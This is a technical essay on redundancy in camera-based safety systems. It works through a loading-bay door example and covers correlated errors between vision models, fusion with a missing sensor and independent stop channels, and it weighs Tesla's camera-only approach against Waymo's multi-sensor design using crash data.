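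NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help estimate crash rates. But total mileage doesn't show how far the cars drove in fog or glare. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter criticising gaps in NHTSA's data on autonomous vehicles and Tesla's use of incomplete safety statistics. Better crash-rate comparisons between fleets could help settle whether FSD is safer overall, but judging the monitor also requires a record of times when the camera was blind and no crash followed.

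### Why the door can simply stop

The loading-bay door's controller can check the camera before each closing and leave the door open if the check fails. If the picture degrades while the door is moving at half a metre a second, and the monitor and motor together take 0.8 seconds to respond, the door travels 40 centimetres before it stops. The owner can measure this distance and include it in the stopping margin.

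The controller should let the door move only while it keeps receiving a fresh signal that the camera is working. If the processor crashes or a cable breaks, the signal ends and the door stops. A design that waits for an alarm before stopping would fail here, because a crashed processor can't send one.

Stopping is safe only if an open door creates no other danger. A fire door has to close in an emergency, so it can't stay open after every camera fault. At an ordinary loading bay, an open door lets in cold air and delays work, so staff will want a way to close it. A suitable override is a switch that moves the door only while someone holds it down, mounted where that person can see the whole opening. The controller should record each use, because frequent overrides suggest the window needs cleaning more often or the monitor raises too many false alarms.

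## Restoring independence with other sensors or a second model

A monitor can keep the door open when the picture is bad, but it can't help when the network misses someone in a clear picture. In that case, the door needs a second channel that detects the people the camera channel misses. An owner can add one in four ways, which differ mainly in what the two channels still share.

| Design | What the parts still share | A failure it leaves at the door |
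|---|---|---|
| A second model on the same camera | Scene light, lens, image sensor and often training data | Mist on the window hides a worker from both models |
| More cameras of the same kind | Scene light, network, training data and updates | Both pictures clearly show a crouching worker, and the network misses the worker in both |
| Several sensors feeding one learned fusion model | Fusion layers, output heads, training labels and processor | The ultrasonic sensor receives an echo from a worker, but the model gives it too little weight |
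| Separate channels that can each stop the door | Relay, motor and sometimes the power supply | The relay sticks |

### How often two vision models make the same mistakes

Adding a second model to the same camera requires only more computing power. It can't protect against darkness or a frozen picture, because both models receive the same data. Its value depends on how often it is right when the first model is wrong.

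Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. Suppose two models are right on fractions a₁ and a₂ of the pictures. If they fail independently, the fraction on which both are right or both are wrong is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the observed fraction is c_obs, the error consistency κ is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ corrects for chance because two independent models that are each right 99% of the time will still both be right or both be wrong on 98% of pictures. It is 0 when the models match no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures. If both models have the same miss rate, κ equals the error correlation ρ.

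Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The highest κ was 0.793, between two networks from different families, with 18 and 121 layers. Humans made different mistakes from the networks. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.07 between people and a standard network, and 0.33 between one person and another. A guard watching the camera's picture might therefore catch more of the network's mistakes than a second network would. However, these images were unusual, and the networks are now old.

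Training two models on different data can make their mistakes less similar than using different architectures does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two copies of one network trained on very different images made less similar mistakes than two different networks trained on the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues' correlations between small networks suggest the same.

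Newer and larger models still share many mistakes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Their results correlated at 0.67 on average within a family of related models and at 0.53 between families. If n models all have the same correlation r with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.67 are thus worth about 1.4. From the full set of correlations, Bugaud estimated that all 17 were worth between 2.5 and 3.6, depending on the test. In one test, the majority outvoted a correct answer from the best model on about 2.5% of the questions.

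Better models may be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models made more strongly correlated errors. This fits the earlier argument that misses concentrate on fewer occasions as systems improve.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested whether pairs of language models accepted the same false claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not remove the shared blind spot. Reading the models' internal signals instead of their answers reduced joint mistakes from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because this method was more accurate, as the errors were at least as correlated as before. A door owner who sees fewer joint misses after adding a model should likewise check whether the models are more independent or just more accurate.

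### A second model or a second camera

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared the two options in a driving simulator. They tested one detector on pictures from several cameras, and several detectors on pictures from the centre camera. The table shows the average share of objects that every version got wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections.

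| Number of versions | Several cameras, one model | One camera, several models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

These results, combined with the share of objects that at least one version got wrong, imply an error correlation of roughly 0.75 for two cameras with one model and 0.4 for two models on one camera, so the errors in both setups are far from independent.

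The choice of models made a large difference. When the second model was an older detector from the same YOLO family, both models were wrong on about 16% of objects, hardly better than adding a camera. With FCOS, which has a different architecture, this fell to 7.8%. The best of the 21 pairs combined FCOS with SSD, even though SSD was the weakest of the five detectors tested individually. An owner should therefore consider how well a second model complements the existing one, not just its own score.

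The comparison probably understates the value of extra cameras. The nearest ones were only 30 centimetres from the centre camera, and Nagao and Machida scored every camera on the objects visible from the centre. The experiment also didn't test dirty lenses or broken cameras, which a second model on the same camera can't compensate for.

At the loading bay, a second camera on the other side of the opening could see a worker crouching behind a stack of boxes, and a splash on one camera's window would leave the other's clear. But a blown lamp fuse would darken both pictures. A supplier may propose using the two cameras as a stereo pair to measure distance, but that measurement fails if either camera fails.

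*Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) uses "redundancy" to mean objects that appear in the training data of two overlapping cameras, rather than backup sensing. Keeping only the label from the more complete view raised a detector's score from 0.66 to 0.70 in one overlapping area. But if one camera fails, the less complete view may be the only one left, so the owner should test each camera with the other covered.

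### Where a learned fusion model combines its sensors

A camera and a sensor that uses another physical signal have different weaknesses. Learned fusion can combine the two at several points, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) group into three types in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*.

| Type | What the system combines | Consequence for independence |
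|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw or lightly processed data, such as lidar points drawn onto a camera picture | Almost all the processing is common, and a knocked camera can misalign the data |
| Middle fusion | Descriptions from a separate encoder for each sensor | The encoders can fail separately, but every result passes through the same later layers |
| Late fusion | Finished detections, or descriptions from just before the output | Each sensor can keep its own detector, but the final combining step is common |

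Even late fusion can lose a correct detection. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe systems that match a lidar detection with a camera detection when their outlines overlap enough. They point out that the logic reconciling the sensors becomes a new dependency. If the software requires a match before it reports a person, it will miss anyone whom either sensor misses.

Training can make a fusion model depend heavily on one sensor. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically off by 10 centimetres in good light, and a simple radar's by 30. If the errors are independent, the best fixed average gives the camera a weight of 0.9 and the radar 0.1, for a typical error of 9.5 centimetres. If the camera's error rises to one metre in the dark, the same weights give a combined error of about 90 centimetres, three times that of the radar alone. A system that accurately estimated the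 camera's current error could change the weights and reduce the combined error to about 29 centimetres.

A neural network can weight its sensors in more complicated ways, but it has to learn when to change those weights. Training adjusts the network in proportion to the remaining error. If the camera already gives the right answer in nearly every training picture, little error is left for learning to use the radar.

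Zhou, Wu and colleagues found such an imbalance in five camera–radar models. Even moderately degraded camera pictures greatly worsened both object detection and distance estimates. Degraded radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection. One reason is that the detectors generally propose objects from the picture first and keep only the radar readings that match. A correct radar echo from a person the camera missed may therefore never reach the output.

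### What happens when one sensor is missing

The clearest test of a fusion model is to remove one sensor. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SB-BEVFusion* with models that combine camera and lidar data in a top-down map of the scene. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Both sensors | Camera only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.011 | 0.564 |
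| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.350 | 0.582 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.200 | 0.645 |

BEVFusion uses both cameras and lidar, but lidar is a single point of failure. Without it, BEVFusion detects almost nothing, even though its cameras still work perfectly. The camera images contain enough information to do much better. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) lists two camera-only detectors that score 0.343 and 0.370 on the same dataset.

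SB-BEVFusion keeps BEVFusion's encoders but changes the fusion step and the training. Essl and colleagues gave the later layers each training example three times, once with both sensors, once with only the camera and once with only lidar. The model averages the two sensors' descriptions when both are available and passes on the remaining one unchanged when a sensor is missing. Performance with one sensor improved a lot, and precision with both did not drop.

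A similar method, called modality dropout, removes sensors at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) removed them with a probability of 15%, and the resulting model kept 85.2% of its mean average precision without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. Some designs can't run with a sensor missing. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports that TransFusion fails without lidar because of its two-stage design, and that SparseFusion needs both sensors.

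*ModalPatch* (2026) describes an add-on that estimates missing sensor data from earlier data. The add-on raised mean average precision by an average of 4.7 percentage points when 10% of the data was missing, and by 11.1 points when 30% was. These estimates may bridge a short gap, but they can't reveal a worker who arrives during it.

A bad sensor can do more harm than a missing one. Under severe motion blur, the averaging version of SB-BEVFusion scored 0.52 on a broader measure of detection quality, compared with 0.70 when Essl and colleagues removed the camera. Disturbed lidar data may explain some of the difference, but Park and colleagues' tests with blocked cameras showed the same pattern. SB-BEVFusion can pass on the lidar data unchanged only if the system treats the camera as missing, which it may not do if a frozen camera is still sending pictures.

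Some models try to estimate how reliable each sensor is. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes one that gives visual information less weight when the estimated uncertainty of that information is high. When sensors failed, the model's score fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an earlier model.

SARFusion keeps separate camera, lidar and combined branches, and a router sends each possible object to one of them. Zhao and colleagues trained the router on degraded data so it would choose the more reliable branch. However, the router uses data from both sensors, so a bad camera image can affect its choice. If only lidar can detect a person but the router chooses the camera branch, the system misses that person. A safety door should stop if any branch detects someone.

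### Can separate encoders count as independent channels?

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke et al., 2026) proposes a model for cars with a separate encoder for each kind of sensor. The encoders feed a shared description of the scene, which several output stages use to detect objects or produce driving commands. If one sensor fails, the others continue to supply information.

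The proposal compares these encoders with the redundant channels in ISO 26262. That standard lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between two channels, each developed to a lower integrity level, if the channels are sufficiently independent. Kirchner and colleagues argue that keeping the encoders separate parallels the standard's requirement that the channels be free from common cause failures. They also compare the fusion stage with the voting and monitoring in conventional safety systems.

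The comparison works for some faults inside an encoder, but not for the whole path to a safety decision. An error in the common fusion or output stage is enough to cause a failure on its own, like the shared causes in the new door's fault tree. Suppose two encoders fail independently, each once in 1,000 cases, while the common stage fails once in 10,000. The system then fails about 101 times in a million, and the common stage causes 100 of those failures, so making the encoders more independent would hardly help.

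The implementation Kirchner and colleagues describe shares even more. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, fills in the gaps and aligns the result with the camera picture, so a wrong camera position can put correct lidar measurements in the wrong place. One vision transformer then processes the fused data. The only encoder that is clearly separate processes the driver's text requests, which can't reveal a pedestrian.

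The comparison with voting is also weak. A conventional voter follows a fixed rule that engineers can check, such as "brake if two of three channels output a brake signal". A transformer's attention weights depend on its training and on each input, so engineers can't tell from the architecture when one sensor will override another. Kirchner and colleagues report no experiments. They leave to future work both verifying that the sensor descriptions are independent and monitoring the fusion stage. Their design may well make a model more tolerant of sensor faults, but it doesn't yet justify treating the encoders as independent safety channels.

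### A small channel that can only stop the door

An independent channel only needs to detect something in the door's path and cut power to the motor. It doesn't have to recognise people or understand the scene. If it can never start the door or cancel a stop from the camera, its false alarms cause delays but no dangerous movement. As before, a fire door is an exception.

An ultrasonic sensor four metres above the floor receives the floor's echo after about 23.3 milliseconds. An echo from the top of a crouching worker, 90 centimetres above the floor, arrives after 18.1 milliseconds. The circuit can stop the door when an echo arrives before 21.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to a height of 30 centimetres. It should also stop the door if no echo arrives. Sound travels more slowly at −10 °C, so the same time limit corresponds to a height of about 50 centimetres. The owner needs to test the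 sensor in winter or correct for temperature.

A simple radar can detect movement from the change in frequency of the returning waves:

Δf = 2vf / c

Here v is the speed towards or away from the radar, f is the radar's frequency and c is the speed of light. Someone approaching a 24-gigahertz radar at 1.4 metres a second changes the frequency of the reflected signal by about 224 hertz. Darkness has no effect, but a person standing still produces almost no change. Neither does someone walking under an overhead radar at the moment they are directly beneath it, because they are then moving neither towards nor away from it. A radar that also measures distance can detect people who are standing still, although nearby metal may complicate its readings.

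A contact edge is a soft rubber strip along the bottom of the door with two conductors inside. Pressure pushes the conductors together, which stops the motor. A resistor at the far end lets the controller distinguish three states. Normal resistance means the edge is ready, almost no resistance means something is pressing it, and an open circuit means a wire has broken. The controller should stop the door in the last two cases.

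The contact edge works in darkness, steam and glare, but it only limits the force after contact, so it can't perform the safety function "stop before contact". If the door moves at half a metre a second and takes a tenth of a second to stop, it travels up to five centimetres after the edge responds. The rubber has to absorb that movement without pressing too hard. Slowing the door to 0.2 metres a second near the floor cuts the distance to two centimetres.

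The second channel must be independent of the camera all the way to the motor. If the ultrasonic sensor sends its signal to the camera's processor, a processor crash can disable both. A safer circuit puts two relay contacts in series, one controlled by each channel, so that opening either contact stops the motor. Each channel should have its own power supply, and its contact should open if that supply fails.

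### Radar and lidar at railway level crossings

Some British level crossings use two kinds of sensor to check that the road is clear before a train arrives. After the barriers close, a radar scans the area between them. Lidar near the ground scans for low objects that the radar might miss, such as a person who has fallen. The signal can let the train proceed only after the equipment detects no obstruction.

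This redundancy is incomplete. Both sensors may detect a standing adult, but the system may depend on lidar to detect someone lying down, so multiplying the two sensors' miss rates would overstate that person's protection. The logic is still useful for the door, because either sensor can prevent the dangerous movement and neither can override the other.

A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and slowing by 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop, so the crossing must be checked and found clear well before the train arrives. That check may not protect someone who climbs over the barrier afterwards. The loading-bay door stops within centimetres, so it can keep checking until it has closed.

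### Removing sensors to suit the operating conditions

Limiting a system's operating conditions, or what it must do after a fault, is sometimes better than adding channels because the system may then need fewer sensors. In their framework for trimming self-driving vehicles, Ferreira and Fallahi start with the operating conditions and list the capabilities each one requires. For every fault, they then decide whether the vehicle must continue driving or only stop safely, and set the minimum capability accordingly.

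In an invented example, perception has to retain 85% of the reference vehicle's capability in normal operation, 70% if the vehicle continues after a fault, and 50% if it only has to stop. Removing sensors one at a time caused 292 additional failures of the directional coverage test when the vehicle had to continue after sensor faults, and 73 when it only had to stop.

For a merger of two sensors, the framework calculates the remaining sensor's new contribution as

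B′ = 1 − (1 − B_h)(1 − ηB_d)

B_h is the contribution of the sensor that stays, B_d is the contribution of the sensor that is removed, and η is the fraction of the removed sensor's function that can be transferred to the other. Suppose two cameras each contribute 0.8 and half of one camera's function can move to the other. The remaining camera then contributes 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the original pair. If it fails, the contribution drops to zero, whereas if one of the original pair failed, the other would still contribute 0.8. Under this framework, a removed sensor therefore doesn't count as a backup.

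Ferreira and Fallahi tested mergers only between sensors of the same kind. They left out mergers between different kinds because these would need further evidence, so the results don't support replacing an ultrasonic sensor with a camera. Their cost model also omits the cost of vehicles standing still after a fault.

For the door, the owner could keep a separate photocell and let the door move only when the floor is bright enough for the camera. The camera would then no longer have to detect people in the dark. The photocell would have to measure light at the floor, away from headlights, because the floor can be too dark for the camera even when it is bright near the ceiling.

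### Comparing the options for the loading-bay door

The next table uses the earlier assumptions for the door. The camera misses one person in 1,000 with the lamps on and 30% of people in the dark. An ultrasonic sensor misses one person in 1,000 inside its cone, which covers 64% of the people under the door. Nagao and Machida's results suggest correlations of about 0.75 for a second camera and 0.4 for a second model. The ultrasonic sensor's misses are independent of the camera's.

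| Design | People missed per million, lamps on | People missed per million, in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| One camera and one model | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Second camera with the same model | 750 | 248,000 |
| Second model on the same camera | 401 | 174,000 |
| Camera and the original ultrasonic sensor | 361 | 108,000 |
| Camera and ultrasonic sensors covering the whole opening | 1 | 300 |

The correlations come from simulated driving and may be higher in the dark, when both models receive the same poor image. The order in the table is more reliable than the exact figures. Keeping only the original ultrasonic sensor leaves a large gap outside its cone. With full ultrasonic coverage, the system misses at most 1,000 people per million, the ultrasonic sensors' own miss rate, even if the camera detects nobody.

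Feeding the ultrasonic readings into the camera's network could remove this protection. The network may still use the readings to reduce false alarms in ordinary operation, such as when the camera mistakes a shadow for a person. But the ultrasonic sensors also need a direct connection to their own relay contact, and the network must not be able to cancel their stop command.

At one joint miss per million with the lamps on, the rest of the circuit matters more than the sensors. If a single shared relay fails to open once in 100,000 stop commands, it adds about ten failures per million. Two relay contacts in series reduce that risk, provided the controller checks each one regularly, since one could otherwise stick unnoticed. A contact edge adds protection for people whom both the camera and the ultrasonic sensors miss.

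The owner can test the separation by disconnecting the motor, switching off the camera and its processor, and temporarily holding the camera's relay contact closed. The owner then places a test object in each part of the opening, and the ultrasonic relay should still give a stop command every time. The owner should then repeat the test with the ultrasonic sensors off and the camera working. If either channel fails to give the command on its own, the two still share something that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

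## Weighing the reasons for removing sensors

Ultrasonic sensors across the whole opening would detect almost everyone the door's camera misses. But every extra sensor costs money, occasionally breaks down, and sometimes stops the door when nothing is in the way. Carmakers have argued about the same trade-off for years. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo, the driverless taxi company, combines cameras with lidar and radar.

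### The case for a single camera system

Removing sensors leaves fewer parts to break. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller quotes Elon Musk's rule that "the best part is no part". Suppose a company runs 100 loading-bay doors, and each sensor or camera lasts 50 years on average. Three sensors per door would mean six failures a year. One camera per door would mean two, and technicians would have fewer devices to align. But a camera failure disables every function at once, so the company saves on repairs without losing safety only if a door stops whenever its camera fails.

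Cost is a stronger reason to remove sensors from cars than from doors. In 2019, according to Miller, a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras and computing added perhaps $2,000. The gap has since narrowed. An early automotive lidar cost at least $75,000 in 2007, but by 2020 its maker was selling car-grade units for around $500. Industry projections put a full set of sensors, including several lidars, at $2,000 to $3,000 by 2030. A door's infrared motion sensor is cheap, so leaving it out saves little beyond the wiring and upkeep.

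A cheaper system can still save lives if it is installed where there was no protection before. Suppose ten doors have no sensors, and ten people a day are under each door as it closes. The budget pays for cameras at all ten doors, or for cameras and full ultrasonic coverage at six. With the lamps on, the ten cameras together miss one person every ten days. The sensors at the six better-equipped doors miss almost nobody, but the other four doors close on 40 people a day with no sensors to stop them. This argument justifies removing working sensors from a door only if the owner spends the savings on a door that has none.

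Cameras also provide information that other sensors can't. Tesla's Andrej Karpathy argued in 2019 that road signs and traffic lights are designed for human eyes. Waymo uses cameras to read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. At the loading bay, a camera can distinguish a person from a pallet, whereas an ultrasonic sensor only measures the distance to the nearest surface.

A learned model can also improve after installation. Miller describes how Tesla finds situations that its network handles badly, collects similar examples from customers' cars, retrains the network and sends it back to the fleet. By 2019, Tesla had data from more than a billion miles of driving, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. A door supplier could use a missed detection at one warehouse to improve the model at all the others, but a faulty update would also reach all of them.

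### Does disagreement between sensors add risk?

Musk goes further and argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes his August 2025 post that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". He asked which sensor takes precedence when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, and said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

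The door example shows how often to expect a camera and ultrasonic sensors to disagree. Suppose the camera raises a false alarm on 1% of closings, and ultrasonic sensors covering the whole opening do so on 2%. Suppose also that, with the lamps on, each system misses one person in 1,000, and that all these errors are independent. The door closes 200 times a day with nobody under it and ten times with someone there.

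| Rule for stopping the door | Needless stops | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2 a day | 3.7 a year |
| Ultrasonic sensors alone | 4 a day | 3.7 a year |
| Either channel can stop the door | 6 a day | 1 in 274 years |
| Both channels must agree | 1 in 25 days | 7.3 a year |
| Any two of three must agree | 1 in 6 days | 1 in 91 years |

If either channel can stop the door, about 3% of closings stop needlessly (1 − 0.99 × 0.98). If both must agree to stop it, this falls to 0.02% (0.01 × 0.02), but the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.999², nearly double that of one channel. The last row adds a radar with the same error rates as the ultrasonic sensors. The benefit of this compromise depends on the three channels failing independently.

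The two channels disagree about six times a day, and there is a person under the door in only about one disagreement in 300. Musk therefore has a point, because the channel that indicates a clear path is nearly always right. But the two possible mistakes don't do equal harm. Let p be the chance that someone is there, H the harm of closing the door on them and F the harm of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

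pH > (1 − p)F

If the probability p that the door will hit someone is one in 300, the door should stop if hitting a person is more than about 300 times as bad as a needless stop. A needless stop delays a delivery by a few seconds, while a closing door can break someone's bones, so either channel should be able to stop the door.

Needless hard braking is dangerous on a motorway. Suppose one unnecessary emergency stop in 100 causes a crash as bad as the one the car was trying to avoid. H is then only 100 times F, so with the same one-in-300 chance of a real obstacle, the car shouldn't brake hard when only one sensor signals an obstacle. It can still slow down gently while it collects more evidence. The rule for combining sensors should therefore be based on how much harm each kind of error causes, and a car may need a different rule from a door.

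Musk asked which sensor wins when they disagree. Neither should always win, because the chance that someone is there depends on the lighting. With the lamps on, that chance is about one in 400 if only the ultrasonic sensors raise an alarm, and about one in 200 if only the camera does. In the dark, the camera misses 30% of people, so the chance is 43% when only the ultrasonic sensors raise an alarm, if everything else stays the same. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted in Electrek, makes the related point that combining imperfect sensors gives a better estimate than any of them gives alone.

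Removing the ultrasonic sensors would end the disagreements, but the camera would still miss 3.7 people a year, and the owner would no longer have any signal that it had missed them.

A poor second sensor can still do more harm than good. If the ultrasonic sensors raised false alarms on 20% of closings, the door would stop about 42 times a day for no reason, and staff would soon disconnect them. Tesla's old radar may have had a similar problem. At 100 metres, a radar with an angular resolution of five degrees can't separate objects less than about nine metres apart, so it can confuse a bridge with a stopped car beneath it. A resolution of one degree would reduce that distance to 1.7 metres.

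Musk's messages suggest that he objected to poor radar. In May 2021, he told Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He also wrote that vision with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Lambert pointed him to existing models and got no reply. Miller reports that Tesla brought back a high-resolution radar in its newer hardware in late 2023, although NHTSA still describes FSD as relying on cameras alone.

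### Do cameras already carry enough information?

Tesla also argues that better software can replace the missing sensors. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI software, told a conference in January 2026 that "the cameras have enough information already" and that the remaining problem is to extract it, as New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026) reported.

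For some failures, he is clearly right. If the network misses a crouching worker in a sharp, well-lit picture, the information was there and better training could fix the problem. But if too little light reached the camera, no network can recover the missing information. The owner can estimate roughly how common each kind of failure is by showing people the pictures in which the network missed a worker. If they can point to the worker, the problem is the network. If they can't, the picture may still hold faint traces that a network could learn to use, but a different kind of sensor is more likely to solve the problem.

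Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, answered the argument in an August 2026 talk. According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he accepted that humans can drive with just their eyes, and called cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he said that for a company that wants to do much better than humans, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

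The door example shows how the curve can flatten. Suppose 1% of people pass under the door in the dark, where the camera misses 30% of them however much training data the supplier adds. With the lamps on, it misses 1,000 in every million people who pass. Overall, it misses 3,990 people in a million. A network that is ten times better with the lamps on reduces this only to 3,099, because 3,000 of the misses happen in the dark. Elluswamy would presumably reply that better software can reduce the 30% too. The dispute is about how much of that 30% is due to the picture and how much to the network. The owner can investigate this with real pictures from the bay.

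The comparison with human eyes matters less for the loading bay door than for a robotaxi, which replaces a human driver. The door's camera replaces an infrared and an ultrasonic sensor that worked in the dark.

Dolgov also said that cameras, lidar and radar are "not backups to each other", because each contributes something different. Cassel and colleagues described this as incomplete redundancy, and it means that an owner shouldn't count three kinds of sensor as three full channels. The others can still help when one fails. TechRadar recounts Dolgov's example of a Waymo car that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and covered a camera. Dolgov conceded that more sensors bring "higher complexity" as well as higher performance, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026).

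Waymo's most relevant evidence is a comparison within its own system. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that the company found visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than without one or more of them. Such a comparison can keep the roads and cars the same, unlike a comparison between companies. But Waymo trains and designs its system around all three kinds, and a model built for cameras from the start might lose less by going without the others.

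*Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes videos that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard engineering, showed at a conference. In them, lidar detected people about to step into the road before the cameras did, and the car stopped or steered around them. The videos show that such cases occur, but not how common they are or how often the cameras detected someone the lidar missed.

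### How Waymo reduced its own sensors

Waymo has also removed sensors. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the company's latest system has 42% fewer, with 13 cameras instead of 29, four lidars instead of five, and six radars. Waymo (2026) explains that each new camera has 17 megapixels, so the car needs fewer cameras to cover every direction. The company also moved more of the processing onto its own chips and fitted the cameras with cleaning systems.

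Waymo cut the number of sensors but kept all three kinds. If mist blinds the cameras, 13 cameras may be no better than 29, but the radar still works. The equivalent for the door would be to replace two old cameras with one better camera and keep the ultrasonic sensor.

Waymo's software has moved closer to Tesla's. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for a few large models instead of separate ones for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, which became impossible to maintain as the system grew. To guard against errors in these large models, Waymo added a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. This system should catch a bad plan, but if it uses the same list of detected objects as the main model, it will also miss any pedestrian missing from that list.

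Musk also wrote in the post that conflict between sensors is why "Waymos can't drive on highways". Electrek noted that Waymo was already testing driverless cars on motorways with its own employees at the time. In November 2025, Waymo opened motorway trips to some public riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025).

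Waymo suspended its motorway service in May 2026 and issued a recall in June, after several cars had driven past traffic cones into lanes closed for construction, EVwire reports. It restarted motorway trips in Phoenix on 29 July and said other cities would follow soon, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo attributed the problem to how its cars performed around construction zones and fixed it in software. Disagreement between sensors is not an obvious explanation, since both cameras and lidar can detect cones. The episode shows that a car with three kinds of sensor can still misjudge what it detects.

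### Braking complaints, braking tests and safety ratings

If conflicts between radar and cameras had been a main cause of needless braking, we would expect complaints to fall once Tesla removed the radar. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints in the previous nine months, roughly the period since Tesla began building those models without radar.

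The complaints are evidence against the idea that removing radar fixed the problem, but they don't show that removing it made the problem worse. Tesla was selling more cars and changing its software at the same time, and press coverage may have prompted more owners to complain. Some 2021 cars still had radar. There was also fewer than one complaint per 1,000 cars, and reporting is voluntary. A useful comparison would need the rate of needless braking per mile in cars with and without radar, running software from the same period.

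Studies of automatic braking show that cameras can work well without radar. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, reported in 2018 that Subarus with a two-camera system called EyeSight had about 35% fewer claims for likely pedestrian injuries than the same models without it. The Subarus without EyeSight had no automatic braking, so the comparison doesn't show what radar would add. Some of the difference may also be because buyers who choose a safety option drive more carefully.

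The track tests described earlier don't show that one type of sensor is better either. At night, the Subaru Forester, which uses EyeSight, did by far the best of the three cars IIHS tested, and the Tesla without radar came second of AAA's four. But the cars also differed in their headlights, brakes and software, and three or four models are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of the sensors.

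Safety ratings provide similar evidence. In 2022, the European testing organisation Euro NCAP gave a Model Y that relied on cameras 98% for its safety assistance systems. That score combines automatic braking with other features, such as lane keeping and speed warnings, and covers a fixed set of situations. A high rating is good evidence that cameras can handle those situations, but little evidence of how well they work in fog, in low sun or with a dirty lens.

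### What robotaxi crash rates show

Waymo has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel, with 271.3 million miles by June 2026. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% rarer. The cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93.

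An independent study by IIHS supports the direction of this result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless-capable cars and judged that an ordinary driver would have told the police about only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

The estimated benefit depends heavily on the method. For San Francisco, Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes, whereas IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human figures to reflect where in the city its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes.

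Both comparisons leave out motorways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so much of the improvement might come from automation itself rather than from lidar or radar.

Tesla's record is much shorter. In July 2026, Elluswamy said the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents", and that this showed cars can drive safely "with just cameras" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in four, so 380,000 miles was too little to support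 the claim.

Later figures are more informative but conflict. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to September, including one that put someone in hospital. *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (DoNews, 2026), a machine-written summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, gives no injuries in 3.1 million miles up to 18 October and says human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same distance.

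Even one injury crash where nine were likely would be a good result for a car with only cameras, but it wouldn't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate would average about two such crashes in 3.1 million miles, and would have none or one nearly 40% of the time.
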